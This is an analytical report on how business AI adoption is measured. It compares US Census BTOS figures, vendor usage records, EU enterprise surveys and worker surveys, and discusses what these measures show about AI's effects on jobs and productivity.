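The vendors' own figures don't reveal how many firms use both, so the total could be anything from 20 to 35 percent:

| Firms that use both vendors | Firms that use at least one |
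| --- | --- |
| 0% | 35% |
| 3% | 32% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 15% | 20% |

If 20 percent of firms used one vendor and 15 percent used another, and firms chose the two independently, 3 percent would use both. The actual overlap is probably larger, since a firm that is keen on AI is likely to try several products. A third vendor used by 10 percent of firms would widen the possible range for the share of firms using at least one vendor to between 20 and 45 percent.

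A survey can narrow the range of possible overlap between the two vendors' customers. BTOS put AI use at 25 percent of businesses in late October 2026. If that figure were exactly right and covered the same kinds of use, at least 10 percent of firms in this example would have to be customers of both vendors. But the overlap estimate would then depend on the survey that the records were supposed to check.

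Matching the two vendors' lists would show what share of firms use at least one of them, as long as the matches were good. If 10 percent of firms used both vendors but a fifth of those matches failed, the measured overlap would be 8 percent, and the measured total would be 27 percent instead of 25. Missed matches always raise the total because each one counts the same firm twice.

### Where the records and the surveys agree

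Usage records are easiest to compare with BTOS by industry. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that Claude use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. The occupations that do most of the programming are concentrated in professional and technical services and information, the two sectors with the highest AI use in BTOS.

Microsoft's county estimates show a similar pattern. After adjusting for age, income and urban type, AI use is higher in counties with more jobs in information, finance and professional services, and lower in those with more manufacturing. Manufacturing was also below the national average in BTOS at the end of 2025. The sources differ on health care. In Microsoft's data, counties with more health care jobs have higher AI use, but the sector was almost exactly average in BTOS in May 2026. Counties with many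 health workers may have other things in common, so Microsoft's result doesn't show that the health workers themselves use AI.

The sources also agree that writing is a major use of generative AI. It was employees' most common use in the Census Bureau's AI supplement, editing is the top activity in OpenAI's data, and documents are the most common product of work conversations with Claude. The percentages aren't comparable, because the supplement counts firms and the companies count messages or conversations. But the agreement is reassuring, because a model that applies labels too readily would make quite different mistakes from a forgetful survey respondent.

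Comparing places across the two sources is harder. In Microsoft's data, the highest-ranked states are Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey. Washington ranks first among large metropolitan areas, which Misra and colleagues attribute partly to federal work. BTOS excludes government, and its state figures exclude multistate companies, so a state could rank high in one source and lower in the other even if both are accurate.

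Agreement about which industries lead doesn't show whether the official level is too low. Microsoft's estimate of 31.3 percent is well above the BTOS rate of about 19 percent from the same months, but it counts people, including students, and covers use at home. It looks low beside the worker survey, in which 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. A little over seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so use at work alone would come to about 32 percent of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure should be higher than that, because it also includes people who use AI only at home or at school. Either its telemetry misses many users, or people who answer online surveys use AI more than others do.

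### What joining the two would take

By matching usage records to its own business register, a statistical office could learn things that neither source can show alone. Suppose a large vendor gave the Census Bureau a list of its business customers. The bureau could check the list for all 200,000 businesses in one round of BTOS, including the roughly 180,000 that didn't answer. If 12 percent of respondents were customers but 16 percent of nonrespondents were, the survey would probably be underestimating AI use. With this many businesses, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

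The bureau could also count the customers that had answered "no". Unlike payment records, usage records would show whether anyone at the firm had used the product during the two weeks the question covered.

To match an AI company's usage records to government business records, a statistical agency would need a shared identifier. The government identifies employers by their tax numbers, but an AI company may have only a customer's billing name, credit card and email domain. A plumber who trades under one name may have registered the business under another and signed up with a personal email address. A large company may have dozens of subsidiaries with separate accounts. Matching on names and addresses works reasonably well for many businesses, but it fails most often for the smallest ones, which carry the most weight in the official adoption rate.

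The law that protects survey answers is an advantage, because it would stop the bureau from telling a vendor which customers had denied using its product. The vendor's contracts with its customers are more of an obstacle, because they often restrict what it can share. The vendor could ask customers for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, just as businesses that answer surveys may differ from those that don't.

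Legally requiring AI companies to share their data would avoid that. The Census Bureau can already require answers to some surveys, including the one that covered manufacturing plants in 2021. But in those surveys firms report on themselves, and a customer list is information about other firms, so the same powers may not cover it. A company forced to share its data might also provide the least useful version.

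The definitions would also have to stay the same over time. A statistical office would need to decide whether a "business user" is a firm with a paid account, a firm whose staff sent at least one message in two weeks, or a firm whose software sends requests automatically. Every vendor would then need to keep applying that definition, even as the vendors' products changed. Anthropic changed its sampling in June 2026 because chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. The change was sensible for a company describing its own product, but it would have caused a break in an official series.

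### Agreements and proposals so far

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that participants in its discussions of federal statistics saw clear benefits in private data but worried about legal barriers and about depending on the companies that supply the data. They thought these companies would need strong security and some incentive to take part. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) also lists difficulty sharing data as a barrier to innovation at statistical agencies.

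The US Labor Department has gone furthest in getting data from technology companies. In August 2026 its acting secretary, Keith Sonderling, said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with technology companies, and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) quotes Sonderling's reason: "the government does not have the data". The information covers how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop. It is meant to supplement the work of the department's Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Sonderling promised to publish the findings.

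How useful this will be depends on whether the companies provide records of individual customers or only summary tables, which wouldn't show how many customers use more than one vendor. The agreements are with the Labor Department, but the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, runs BTOS. The Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own list of employers and could do some matching if it received customers' names, but it couldn't compare the results with BTOS answers unless the two agencies shared data.

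The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced on April 30, 2026, would create a more formal system. AI companies and their large customers could choose to send the Labor Department summaries of how people use AI, broken down by type of task, place, age group and time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the system in coordination with the Census Bureau and publish a free database. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed the bill (Office of Senator Warner, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026).

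The bill would make participation voluntary, and federal agencies could not treat a company worse for refusing. Participants could not submit data about specific employers or customers, or anything that their contracts forbid them to disclose. These limits protect privacy, but they also prevent agencies from matching usage records to individual businesses. The database could show that coding made up a larger share of AI use in Texas than in Ohio, but not what share of Texan businesses used AI.

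The data would also be older than the survey's. Companies could submit only information at least 91 days old, whereas the Census Bureau published its early October figures 18 days after the period they covered. Because the government could not attribute published data to any company, readers might not know when one had dropped out. If a provider popular with programmers stopped taking part, coding's share of AI use would appear to fall.

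*Anthropic signs Australian government AI deal, will share usage data* reports a similar arrangement abroad. Under a memorandum of understanding, Anthropic will share Economic Index data with the Australian government, including patterns by industry and occupation. The data could help officials see what people use Claude for, but Anthropic guesses occupations from tasks, and the index leaves out businesses that don't use Claude.

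A smaller project might achieve more than any of these. A vendor could give a statistical office a confidential list of its business customers for one two-week period, with the dates each was active. The office could match the list to one round of its survey and publish only how many customers answered "yes", "no" or "do not know", and how many did not reply. This would be the first direct measurement of how often businesses that use AI tell the government they don't, though it wouldn't produce a national adoption rate.

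## Whether national figures can be compared

In early 2025, about 20 percent of firms in the European Union used AI, according to the EU enterprise ICT survey, and about 7 percent of American firms did, according to the Census Bureau's BTOS. These figures are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau was still asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. The European survey has a follow-up question on nearly the same thing, and by that measure the US rate was higher, at 7 percent compared with 4 percent in the EU.

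*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI adoption in Europe and the US, includes this comparison. It is also probably the source of the 7 and 17 percent that Castellacci quotes. If so, both figures come from the regular BTOS question, under its old and new wording.

### The European survey

National statistical offices carry out the EU's annual survey of information and communication technology (ICT) in enterprises, using a model questionnaire from Eurostat. In 2025 they surveyed 157,000 of about 1.53 million firms with ten or more employees and self-employed persons (Eurostat, 2025). Countries may also survey smaller firms, but the EU AI adoption rate excludes them.

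The questions on AI date from 2021 and have appeared every year since 2023. The main one is "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" A firm counts as a user if it ticks at least one item on this list:

- analyzing written language
- converting speech into a form that machines can read
- generating text, speech or program code
- recognizing objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
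- automating workflows or helping with decisions
- machines that move on their own, such as robots and drones
- generating pictures, video or sound (added in 2025)

Firms that use AI then answer questions about seven business functions, including marketing, logistics and production. Eurostat wants answers from the ICT manager or, in smaller firms, the managing director or owner. It excludes anyone who deals only with accounting, whereas the Census Bureau's test respondents included accounting staff.

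The survey leaves out farming, mining, finance, education, health care and public administration. Finance is the most important omission for a comparison with the US, where it is one of the sectors that use AI most.

EU law requires member states to supply the statistics, but national rules determine whether firms have to answer. Each country describes nonresponse in its own quality report, so there is no single EU response rate to compare with the 10 percent in BTOS. Response is also low in Denmark, where Statistics Denmark runs separate surveys of AI use. Pulito and colleagues report response rates for these surveys of 23.1 percent in 2023 and 18.9 percent in 2024.

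The offices collect answers in the first quarter of the year, and Eurostat normally publishes the results in December. The 2026 results had not appeared by December 5, 2026, so the latest European figures describe early 2025.

Changing the questionnaire takes even longer. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger 2024) gives the timetable for the EU's companion survey of households. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the legal acts for the 2023 questionnaire were already in force and the 2024 questionnaire was nearly finished, so the first EU-wide questions about individuals' use of AI could not be added until 2025. The Census Bureau, by contrast, changed the term it used for AI in its business survey 20 days after an executive order.

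### From Romania to Denmark

The share of EU firms using AI rose only slightly at first, from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 8.1 percent in 2023, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). It then more than doubled by 2025. The table shows the three countries with the highest rates in 2025 and two of those with the lowest. The 2023 figures for individual countries other than Bulgaria come from subtracting the increases given in EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*.

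| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Finland | | 24.3% | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 10.4% | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| EU | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Bulgaria | 3.6% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Romania | 1.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Finland's 2024 figure is calculated from the 13.5-point rise reported in Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025). Its 2023 figure is missing because EU Reporter lists no Finnish increase between 2023 and 2024.

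Bick and colleagues found that the ranking of countries by AI adoption changed little between 2021 and 2025, while the gaps between them widened. The standard deviation of national adoption rates roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points.

Surveys of workers rank countries similarly to surveys of firms. Across 33 countries, the correlation between the share of firms and the share of workers using AI was 0.73. The broad order is therefore believable, but small differences are less reliable. Eurostat warns that translation, reference periods and the treatment of nonresponse sometimes vary between countries. These variations could not account for the whole gap between Romania, at 5 percent, and Denmark, at 42 percent, but they could easily reverse the order of Bulgaria, at 8.5 percent, and Poland, at 8.4 percent.

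### Denmark's 14.5-point rise

Denmark's rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between early 2024 and early 2025, and the list of technologies grew from seven items to eight in the same year. A firm that used AI only to make pictures for its website would have counted as a user in 2025 but not in 2024. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* put use of the new item at 9.5 percent of EU firms, second only to text analysis at 11.8 percent.

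At most 8.2 percent of EU firms (20.0 − 11.8) can have ticked only the new item, because firms that analyze text with AI would have counted as users without it. The EU rate rose by only 6.5 points, so the longer list could in theory explain the whole increase.

Most firms that make pictures with AI probably also write with it, so it is unlikely that every firm that ticked the new item ticked nothing else. If one in five did, the item added 1.9 points to the EU rate. AI use is about twice as common in Denmark, so under the same assumption the item would account for roughly 4 points of the 14.5-point increase there.

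Denmark's rate had also risen by 12.4 points the year before, and Sweden's by 14.7, both measured with the old list. If Danish firms had taken up AI at the same pace again, the new item would account for only about two points. Some of the firms that ticked it were probably new to AI, since Bick and colleagues note that tools for making images and sound improved greatly that year.

It is harder to tell how much came from firms recognizing AI they already had. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a United Nations telecommunications conference, lists recognizing AI among the main difficulties. Many products now contain AI or claim to, and respondents struggle to tell it from ordinary software.

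In autumn 2024, between the two rounds of the EU survey, Statistics Denmark ran its own survey, in which roughly half of the firms reported using generative AI. In the EU survey a few months later, only 42 percent reported using any kind of AI. The firms in Statistics Denmark's survey had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 in the population, so if the one-half figure is unweighted, it is too high for Danish firms in general. Still, it suggests that quite a few firms were using generative AI before they reported it to the EU survey.

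The national offices could measure the effect of the list by recalculating the 2025 rate without the new item. Eurostat couldn't do this itself, because the offices send it only totals.

Researchers already use the figures as one series. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds a positive relationship between AI adoption in 2021–2025 and labor productivity. A longer list would do little harm to such a study if it raised every country's adoption rate equally, but it could distort the result if it raised the rate more in countries where firms were already keen on AI.

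### The official surveys side by side

Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms about AI at the end of 2023 in its Management and Expectations Survey. Bick and colleagues report that 2 percent of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 20 percent of the best-managed tenth. The table lists this survey alongside the EU, US and Danish surveys.

| Survey | What it covers | Period | Smallest firms | Frequency | Latest figure |
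| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU enterprise ICT survey | Any of eight AI technologies | Current use | 10 employees | Yearly | 20.0% (early 2025) |
| US BTOS | AI, now "Super Intelligence", in any business function | Last two weeks | 1 employee | Every two weeks | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) |
| UK Management and Expectations Survey | AI technologies | Current use | 10 employees | Occasional | 2% to 20%, by management score (late 2023) |
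| Danish AI survey | Separate AI technologies | Current use | 5 employees | 2023 and 2024 | About half, generative AI only (autumn 2024) |

The size threshold is the easiest difference to remove. Bick and colleagues recalculated the BTOS rate using only firms with ten or more employees, which raised the November 2025 figure from 17.3 to 19.4 percent.

Willison's averages by firm size allow a similar calculation for the 12 weeks to October 4, 2026. AI use was about 23 percent among American firms with 10 to 49 employees, about 30 percent among those with 50 to 249, and 40.7 percent among larger ones. Of all EU firms with ten or more employees, 83 percent are in the smallest of these classes, 14 percent in the middle one and 3 percent in the largest. With that mix of sizes, the American rate would be:

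(0.83 × 23) + (0.14 × 30) + (0.03 × 40.7) = 24.5 percent

This is only about a point above the 23.3 percent for American firms of all sizes, so the threshold explains little.

The difference in survey dates matters more. The EU's rate of 20.0 percent comes from answers about nine months older than those behind the adjusted American rate of 19.4 percent. If the EU rate kept rising by 6.5 percentage points a year, it was near 25 percent by November 2025.

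Most of the remaining differences lower the American rate. BTOS asks about use in the last two weeks instead of current use, and its "do not know" answers take about two points off the rate. Including finance raises the rate slightly. If one firm in twenty is in finance and the sector's rate is 14 points above average, leaving finance out would lower the American figure by 0.7 points.

The list of technologies is probably the largest remaining difference. The Census Bureau used a similar list in its first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, which named 18 technologies used in production. The supplement found that 8.8 percent of firms used AI, compared with 5.0 percent from the regular question. It also covered six months instead of two weeks, so the list can't explain the whole increase. Multiplying the US figure of 19.4 percent by the ratio of those two results gives about 34 percent,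 which would put the US well ahead of Europe.

Bick and colleagues used European data to estimate the share of American firms that use AI for any purpose. Across European countries, this share is on average five times the share using AI in production, and the two are strongly correlated (0.86). Applying this relationship to the American production rate in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34 percent for all firms, or 30 percent for firms with ten or more employees.

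This projection is probably too high. The European question about "production or service processes" gives examples such as predictive maintenance, defect detection, drones and assembly robots. An advertising agency that writes copy with AI might not think the question applies to it, but could easily answer yes to the old American question about producing services. If so, the European production rate is too low for a fair comparison, and the factor of five is too large for the US.

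### Asking workers in seven countries

Bick and colleagues also asked workers in the US, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands the same question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A commercial survey company ran the survey online in all seven countries at once. It collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce by age, sex, education, income and other traits.

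In 2026, 43 percent of American workers said they used generative AI, compared with an average of 32 percent in the six European countries. The European rates ranged from 25.6 percent in Italy to 36.3 percent in the UK. The relative gap was wider for time spent. American workers used generative AI for 5.2 percent of their working hours, roughly twice the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

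The gap between American and European workers remains when both are asked the same question. Bick and colleagues estimated how much smaller it would be if Europe had the same mix of workers and employers as the US. The gap averaged 10.9 points over both rounds, and differences in occupation, industry, firm size, age, education and sex accounted for 6.1 of those points. These differences accounted for the whole gap in Sweden, but British workers would have used AI even less if the UK had the American mix.

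Adding whether employers encourage AI use accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap in every country except the UK. Encouragement may lead people to use AI, but this result doesn't establish that it does. Employers may encourage AI use because their staff already use it, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice the encouragement.

The workers came from an online panel, not a random sample, and in some countries the measured rate depends heavily on which survey is used. The EU's household survey, which asks about AI use for work in the last three months, gives rates within four percentage points of the worker survey's in France, Sweden and the Netherlands. The two surveys differ by 9.9 points in Germany and by 12.5 in Italy, where the difference is larger than the average gap between Europe and the US.

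### Asking firms the same question

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, surveys firms in the EU and the US. EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025) reported that 37 percent of EU firms and 36 percent of US firms used generative AI. The survey covers businesses outside finance with five or more employees. Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025* reports 11,990 interviews in the EU and 801 in the US.

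The American figure comes from 801 interviews, so its standard error is about 1.7 points, and weighting probably makes it larger. The US could therefore be a few points ahead, but a lead as large as the 11 points found among workers is very unlikely.

American firms do appear to use generative AI more widely once they have it. In the same survey, 81 percent of US firms using it and 55 percent of EU firms using it applied it in more than two activities, according to Finance Connect. Multiplied by the adoption rates, these figures imply that about 29 percent of all US firms and 20 percent of all EU firms used it that broadly. This would reconcile the two studies, because similar shares of firms have adopted generative AI but more of the staff use it in American ones.

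The estimated difference in productivity growth between the US and Europe depends on whether AI use is measured among workers or firms. Bick and colleagues found that American industries with more AI users had faster productivity growth. Applying that relationship to the 11-point gap in AI use among workers implies that US productivity grew about 4 points more than Europe's between 2019 and 2025, though they stress that the link may not be causal. The same calculation with the EIB's figures for firms would give a difference of about zero.

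The executive surveys can also be checked against the EU survey in Germany, which put AI use at 26 percent of firms in 2025, while Yotzov and colleagues got 65 percent from executives. For generating text, the figures were 9 percent and 46 percent. Uninformed respondents are a weak explanation for the gap, because the EU survey is aimed at the people in charge of ICT. Both surveys also use a list of technologies and cover current use.

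Weighting by employment explains some of this. Bick and colleagues suggest that question order also contributes, because the executives answer a question about their own use of AI just before the one about their firm. Someone who has just reported using a chatbot may be more inclined to say that the firm uses one. Dropping the personal question for a random half of the panel would show whether it affects answers about the firm.

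Asking a different question can alone raise the European rate, too. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that, in an October 2026 survey for the European Commission, 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management". That is twice Eurostat's rate for early 2025, but algorithmic management includes digital tools for scheduling staff that may contain no AI.

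### Work on common definitions

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has tried to make official surveys more comparable. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys*, one of its digital economy papers, compares the AI definitions and questions in surveys from selected member countries. The OECD's own definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Pulito and colleagues follow this definition in their work on Denmark.

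A common definition alone would not make the rates comparable. A spam filter fits the OECD's wording, but few shopkeepers would report using one. The offices would also need to agree on the question, the list of examples, the period and the size of firm. Each change a country made would break its time series, and the ITU presentation lists this conflict between keeping up with AI and measuring it consistently as one of Eurostat's challenges.

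Work on surveys of individuals is at an earlier stage. An expert group is exploring how household surveys could measure AI use comparably across countries (ITU 2025). Bick and colleagues also want the business surveys to be more closely aligned. Like Goldschlag, they want the Current Population Survey to include questions about AI.

Statistical offices could get a fair comparison while keeping their own questions. The Census Bureau could put the European list to a random half of one BTOS panel, which would yield about 10,000 answers. Even if only a fifth came from firms with ten or more employees, a rate of 30 percent would have a standard error of about one point, small enough to distinguish the 19 percent that BTOS measured in November 2025 from the 30 percent or more that the European relationship predicts. Asking in the same months as the EU survey would also remove the difference in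 timing. The wording still couldn't match exactly, because the executive order requires the American form to say "Super Intelligence" where the European one says "AI".

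## What policy can rest on these figures

An adoption rate can be wrong by several points and still be good enough for policy, as long as the error wouldn't change the decision. Official surveys usually meet that standard for questions about which firms have taken up AI. They provide much weaker evidence about AI's effects on jobs and productivity, which are what governments most want to know about.

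| Policy question | Most suitable measure | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do small firms lag? | BTOS, by firm size | Whether those firms would gain from AI |
| Has the EU met its 2030 target? | EU enterprise ICT survey | How much of the progress is AI |
| Is AI costing jobs? | Survey answers linked to payroll records | Effects that also reach firms without AI |
| Does AI raise productivity? | Survey answers linked to firms' accounts | Gains that official output figures miss |

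### Whether small firms lag

BTOS is well suited to comparing small and large firms, because both answer the same form in the same weeks. In autumn 2026, the adoption rate was 17 percentage points higher among the largest firms than among the smallest, far more than sampling error could explain.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening. The Census Bureau found growth only among firms with at least 20 employees in the months to May 2026, when the rate for the smallest firms was below 20 percent. Willison's averages show that the smallest firms' rate had risen by at least three points by autumn, similar to the rise for the largest firms, so the smallest seem to have kept pace after May. A government that launched a program in May to stop the gap from widening might have been responding to a trend that had already ended.

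A gap in adoption also doesn't show that small firms need help. In the winter of 2023–24, Bonney and colleagues found that 80.9 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI thought it didn't apply to them. Only 7.3 percent said they didn't know enough about what AI could do, and even fewer blamed cost, skills or regulation. Taken at face value, these answers mean that subsidies or training would persuade few of these businesses to adopt AI. But people who know little about AI may also say that it doesn't apply to their business. For example, a barber may say so without knowing that AI could take bookings.

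Whether small firms lag in AI adoption also depends on what counts as adoption. In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, asked Danish workers specifically about chatbots and found that employers that encouraged chatbot use were not systematically larger than others, although larger firms were more likely to have their own chatbot. Small firms may lag in AI that takes money and specialists to set up, but not in tools that anyone can open in a browser.

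### Whether Europe meets its target

The EU's Digital Decade target is for at least 75 percent of firms to use cloud computing, AI or data analytics by 2030. Any one of the three is enough, so a firm that keeps its accounts on a cloud service and uses no AI counts toward the target.

The EU enterprise ICT survey is the right source, because national offices can ask the same firms about all three technologies and count those that use at least one. The separate rates for each technology aren't enough, because they don't show how many firms use more than one.

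European firms could meet the 75 percent target through cloud computing alone while AI use stayed at its 2025 level of 20 percent, so meeting it wouldn't show that they had taken up AI. Even if AI use kept rising by 6.5 points a year, it would reach only about 52 percent in early 2030. Officials who care about AI need to follow the AI rate separately and allow for the technology that Eurostat added to its AI list in 2025.

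### What businesses report about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses that use AI how it affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok sets out the answers:

| Effect of AI on total employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are shares of businesses that use AI. About 18 percent of businesses used it in the winter of 2025–26, so those reporting a decrease made up about 0.4 percent of all businesses. The answers were similar across firm sizes, and at least 92 percent of AI users reported no change in every sector except information. Tabarrok considers this unusually direct evidence that most firms using AI don't yet see any effect on their total employment.

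In the winter of 2023–24, 6.5 percent of firms that planned to use AI thought it would raise their employment within six months, and 6.1 percent thought it would lower it. Two years later, the shares reporting an actual increase or decrease were still close to 2 percent each. This suggests that businesses expected AI to change their staffing sooner than it did, though it isn't a strict test of the forecasts because the later answers cover a different period and a broader group of AI users.

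An older official survey found larger shares of firms reporting that AI had changed their employment. In data cited by ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, 13.7 percent of 97,227 firms that used AI said it had increased their number of workers, and 6.9 percent said it had reduced it. The figures probably come from an edition of the Annual Business Survey (ABS) that asked about several years rather than six months, so the larger shares don't show that earlier kinds of AI affected employment more.

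Businesses also reported whether AI had taken over tasks from employees. About 27 percent of AI users said it had in the winter of 2023–24, and 10 percent did two years later. Tabarrok points out that among these firms, the share that had handed over a moderate or large number of tasks rose from about 15 to 29 percent. But firms that had handed over that many tasks fell from about 4 to 3 percent of all AI users, because a smaller share of users reported any substitution. The newer AI users probably include many that use it only for light office work.

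### What the answers on jobs leave out

The bureau asks firms whether AI increased or decreased their headcount, but not by how much. If 23 firms each hired one person because of AI and 20 firms each cut 50 jobs, the survey would show more increases than decreases despite a net loss of 977 jobs.

Weighting the answers by employment doesn't solve this, because the weights reflect a firm's size, not how many jobs it added or cut. Large firms' answers are also the least informative. When the bureau asked in 2023–24 whether AI had replaced employees' tasks, 8.1 percent of AI-using firms answered "do not know", but those firms had 36.9 percent of the jobs.

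Hiring that never happened is even harder to detect. If a firm planned to take on three graduates and used AI instead, its staff stays the same size and it can truthfully report no change. Payroll data suggest that this matters. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found no widespread job losses from AI, but it did find a growing employment shortfall among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work. By June 2026 their employment was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Most of the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs.

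Unemployment figures do not show this. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, used the government's household survey to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. It found that since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The two findings are compatible because the comparison covers workers of all ages and leaves out graduates who have never had a job, since they have no previous occupation to be classified under.

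BTOS also misses jobs lost at firms whose rivals use AI. Suppose one translation agency adopts AI, wins customers from another and hires two people, while the other agency lays off six. The first reports that AI increased its headcount. The second doesn't use AI, so it isn't asked about AI's effect on headcount, and if it closes it won't answer the survey. The survey would show AI creating jobs, even though the two agencies together employ four fewer people.

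Counts of announced layoffs do include the number of jobs cut. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These figures depend on the reasons employers give, and an executive may find it easier to credit AI than to admit that sales are falling. The counts also leave out jobs that employers never advertised.

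A government can reasonably conclude from the BTOS answers that few AI-using firms think AI has changed their total employment, but it can't use those answers to estimate how many people will need unemployment benefits.

### What linked data can test

The best way to find out whether AI affects jobs is to compare how employment and pay changed at firms that adopted it and at similar firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard did this with Statistics Denmark. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they used the digital mailbox that every Dane has to invite 115,000 workers to answer a survey about chatbots. About 25,000 responded each time, from some 7,000 workplaces. Each worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers.

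Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to tax records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison:

Estimated effect = change among adopters − change among comparable non-adopters

For example, if earnings rose by 6 percent among people who used chatbots and by 5 percent among similar people who didn't, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point. The method removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation. The estimate is valid only if both groups' earnings would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

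Using records to June 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects above 1 percent. Their follow-up, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), extended the records to December 2024. Its estimates were still centered on zero but could rule out only effects above 2 percent.

The follow-up also tested whether AI explained the decline in jobs for young workers. Denmark had a similar decline in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces had. The two groups also did not differ in total employment, hiring or departures. Payroll data alone couldn't have shown this, because they don't record which employers had adopted AI.

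In the US, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, according to a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The effects of AI may really differ between Denmark and the US, but the studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, while an earlier version of the American study identified adopters by their job advertisements for generative AI skills. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably making bigger changes than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT. Linking BTOS answers to job records, as Goldschlag has urged, could help resolve the disagreement.

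Even at workplaces in the Danish study that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them on the job, which makes differences between workplaces harder to detect. Like BTOS, the study's method also misses effects on rival firms. If AI reduced hiring across a whole occupation equally at firms with and without it, the estimated effect would be zero.

The records are also two years old. Soto and colleagues note that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every several months. The study is therefore good evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about the agents firms use now.

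The Danish survey is a model for BTOS in how it dealt with a low response rate. Only about 22 percent of the people invited took part, so Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the incentives for answering to check whether people who needed more persuasion differed from those who answered readily. The findings held for both groups.

### Whether AI raises productivity

Productivity is output per hour of work, and BTOS doesn't measure how much businesses produce or how many hours their employees work. Soto and colleagues grouped US industries by how much of their work AI could affect, then compared their productivity. The most exposed industries, such as finance and information, appeared to have faster productivity growth, but the trends had been fairly steady. A widening gap between exposed industries and the rest could be an early sign that AI was raising productivity. By July 2026, Soto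 and colleagues had found no broad effect in the national figures.

AI's effect on productivity may still be too small to see in national statistics. Danish users reported that chatbots saved them 2.8 percent of their working hours in 2024. If the 45 percent of American workers who use generative AI saved the same share of their time, and used all of it productively, national productivity would be about 1.3 percent higher. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to May 2026, that gain is less than 0.4 points a year and would be easy to miss among the other things that affect productivity.

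Official statistics can also miss real gains. Statisticians often estimate the output of service industries from revenue. If a bookkeeping firm uses AI to serve twice as many clients at half the price, its revenue stays the same. Unless the official price index captures the lower price, the firm's output will appear unchanged.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead. Pulito and colleagues found that adoption depended mainly on what firms already had, such as digital systems and educated staff, rather than on how well they were performing. Firms with those advantages might have become more productive without AI. Following the same firms before and after adoption would be more convincing, but the Danish company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

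For now, governments have forecasts of AI's economic effects. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the same period. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent. A finance ministry could use the executives' numbers as one scenario for tax revenue, but they don't measure what has already happened.

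### What governments have asked for

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on the labor market using data they already collected, such as BTOS. That is a reasonable place to start, but BTOS measures adoption better than it measures AI's effects on jobs.

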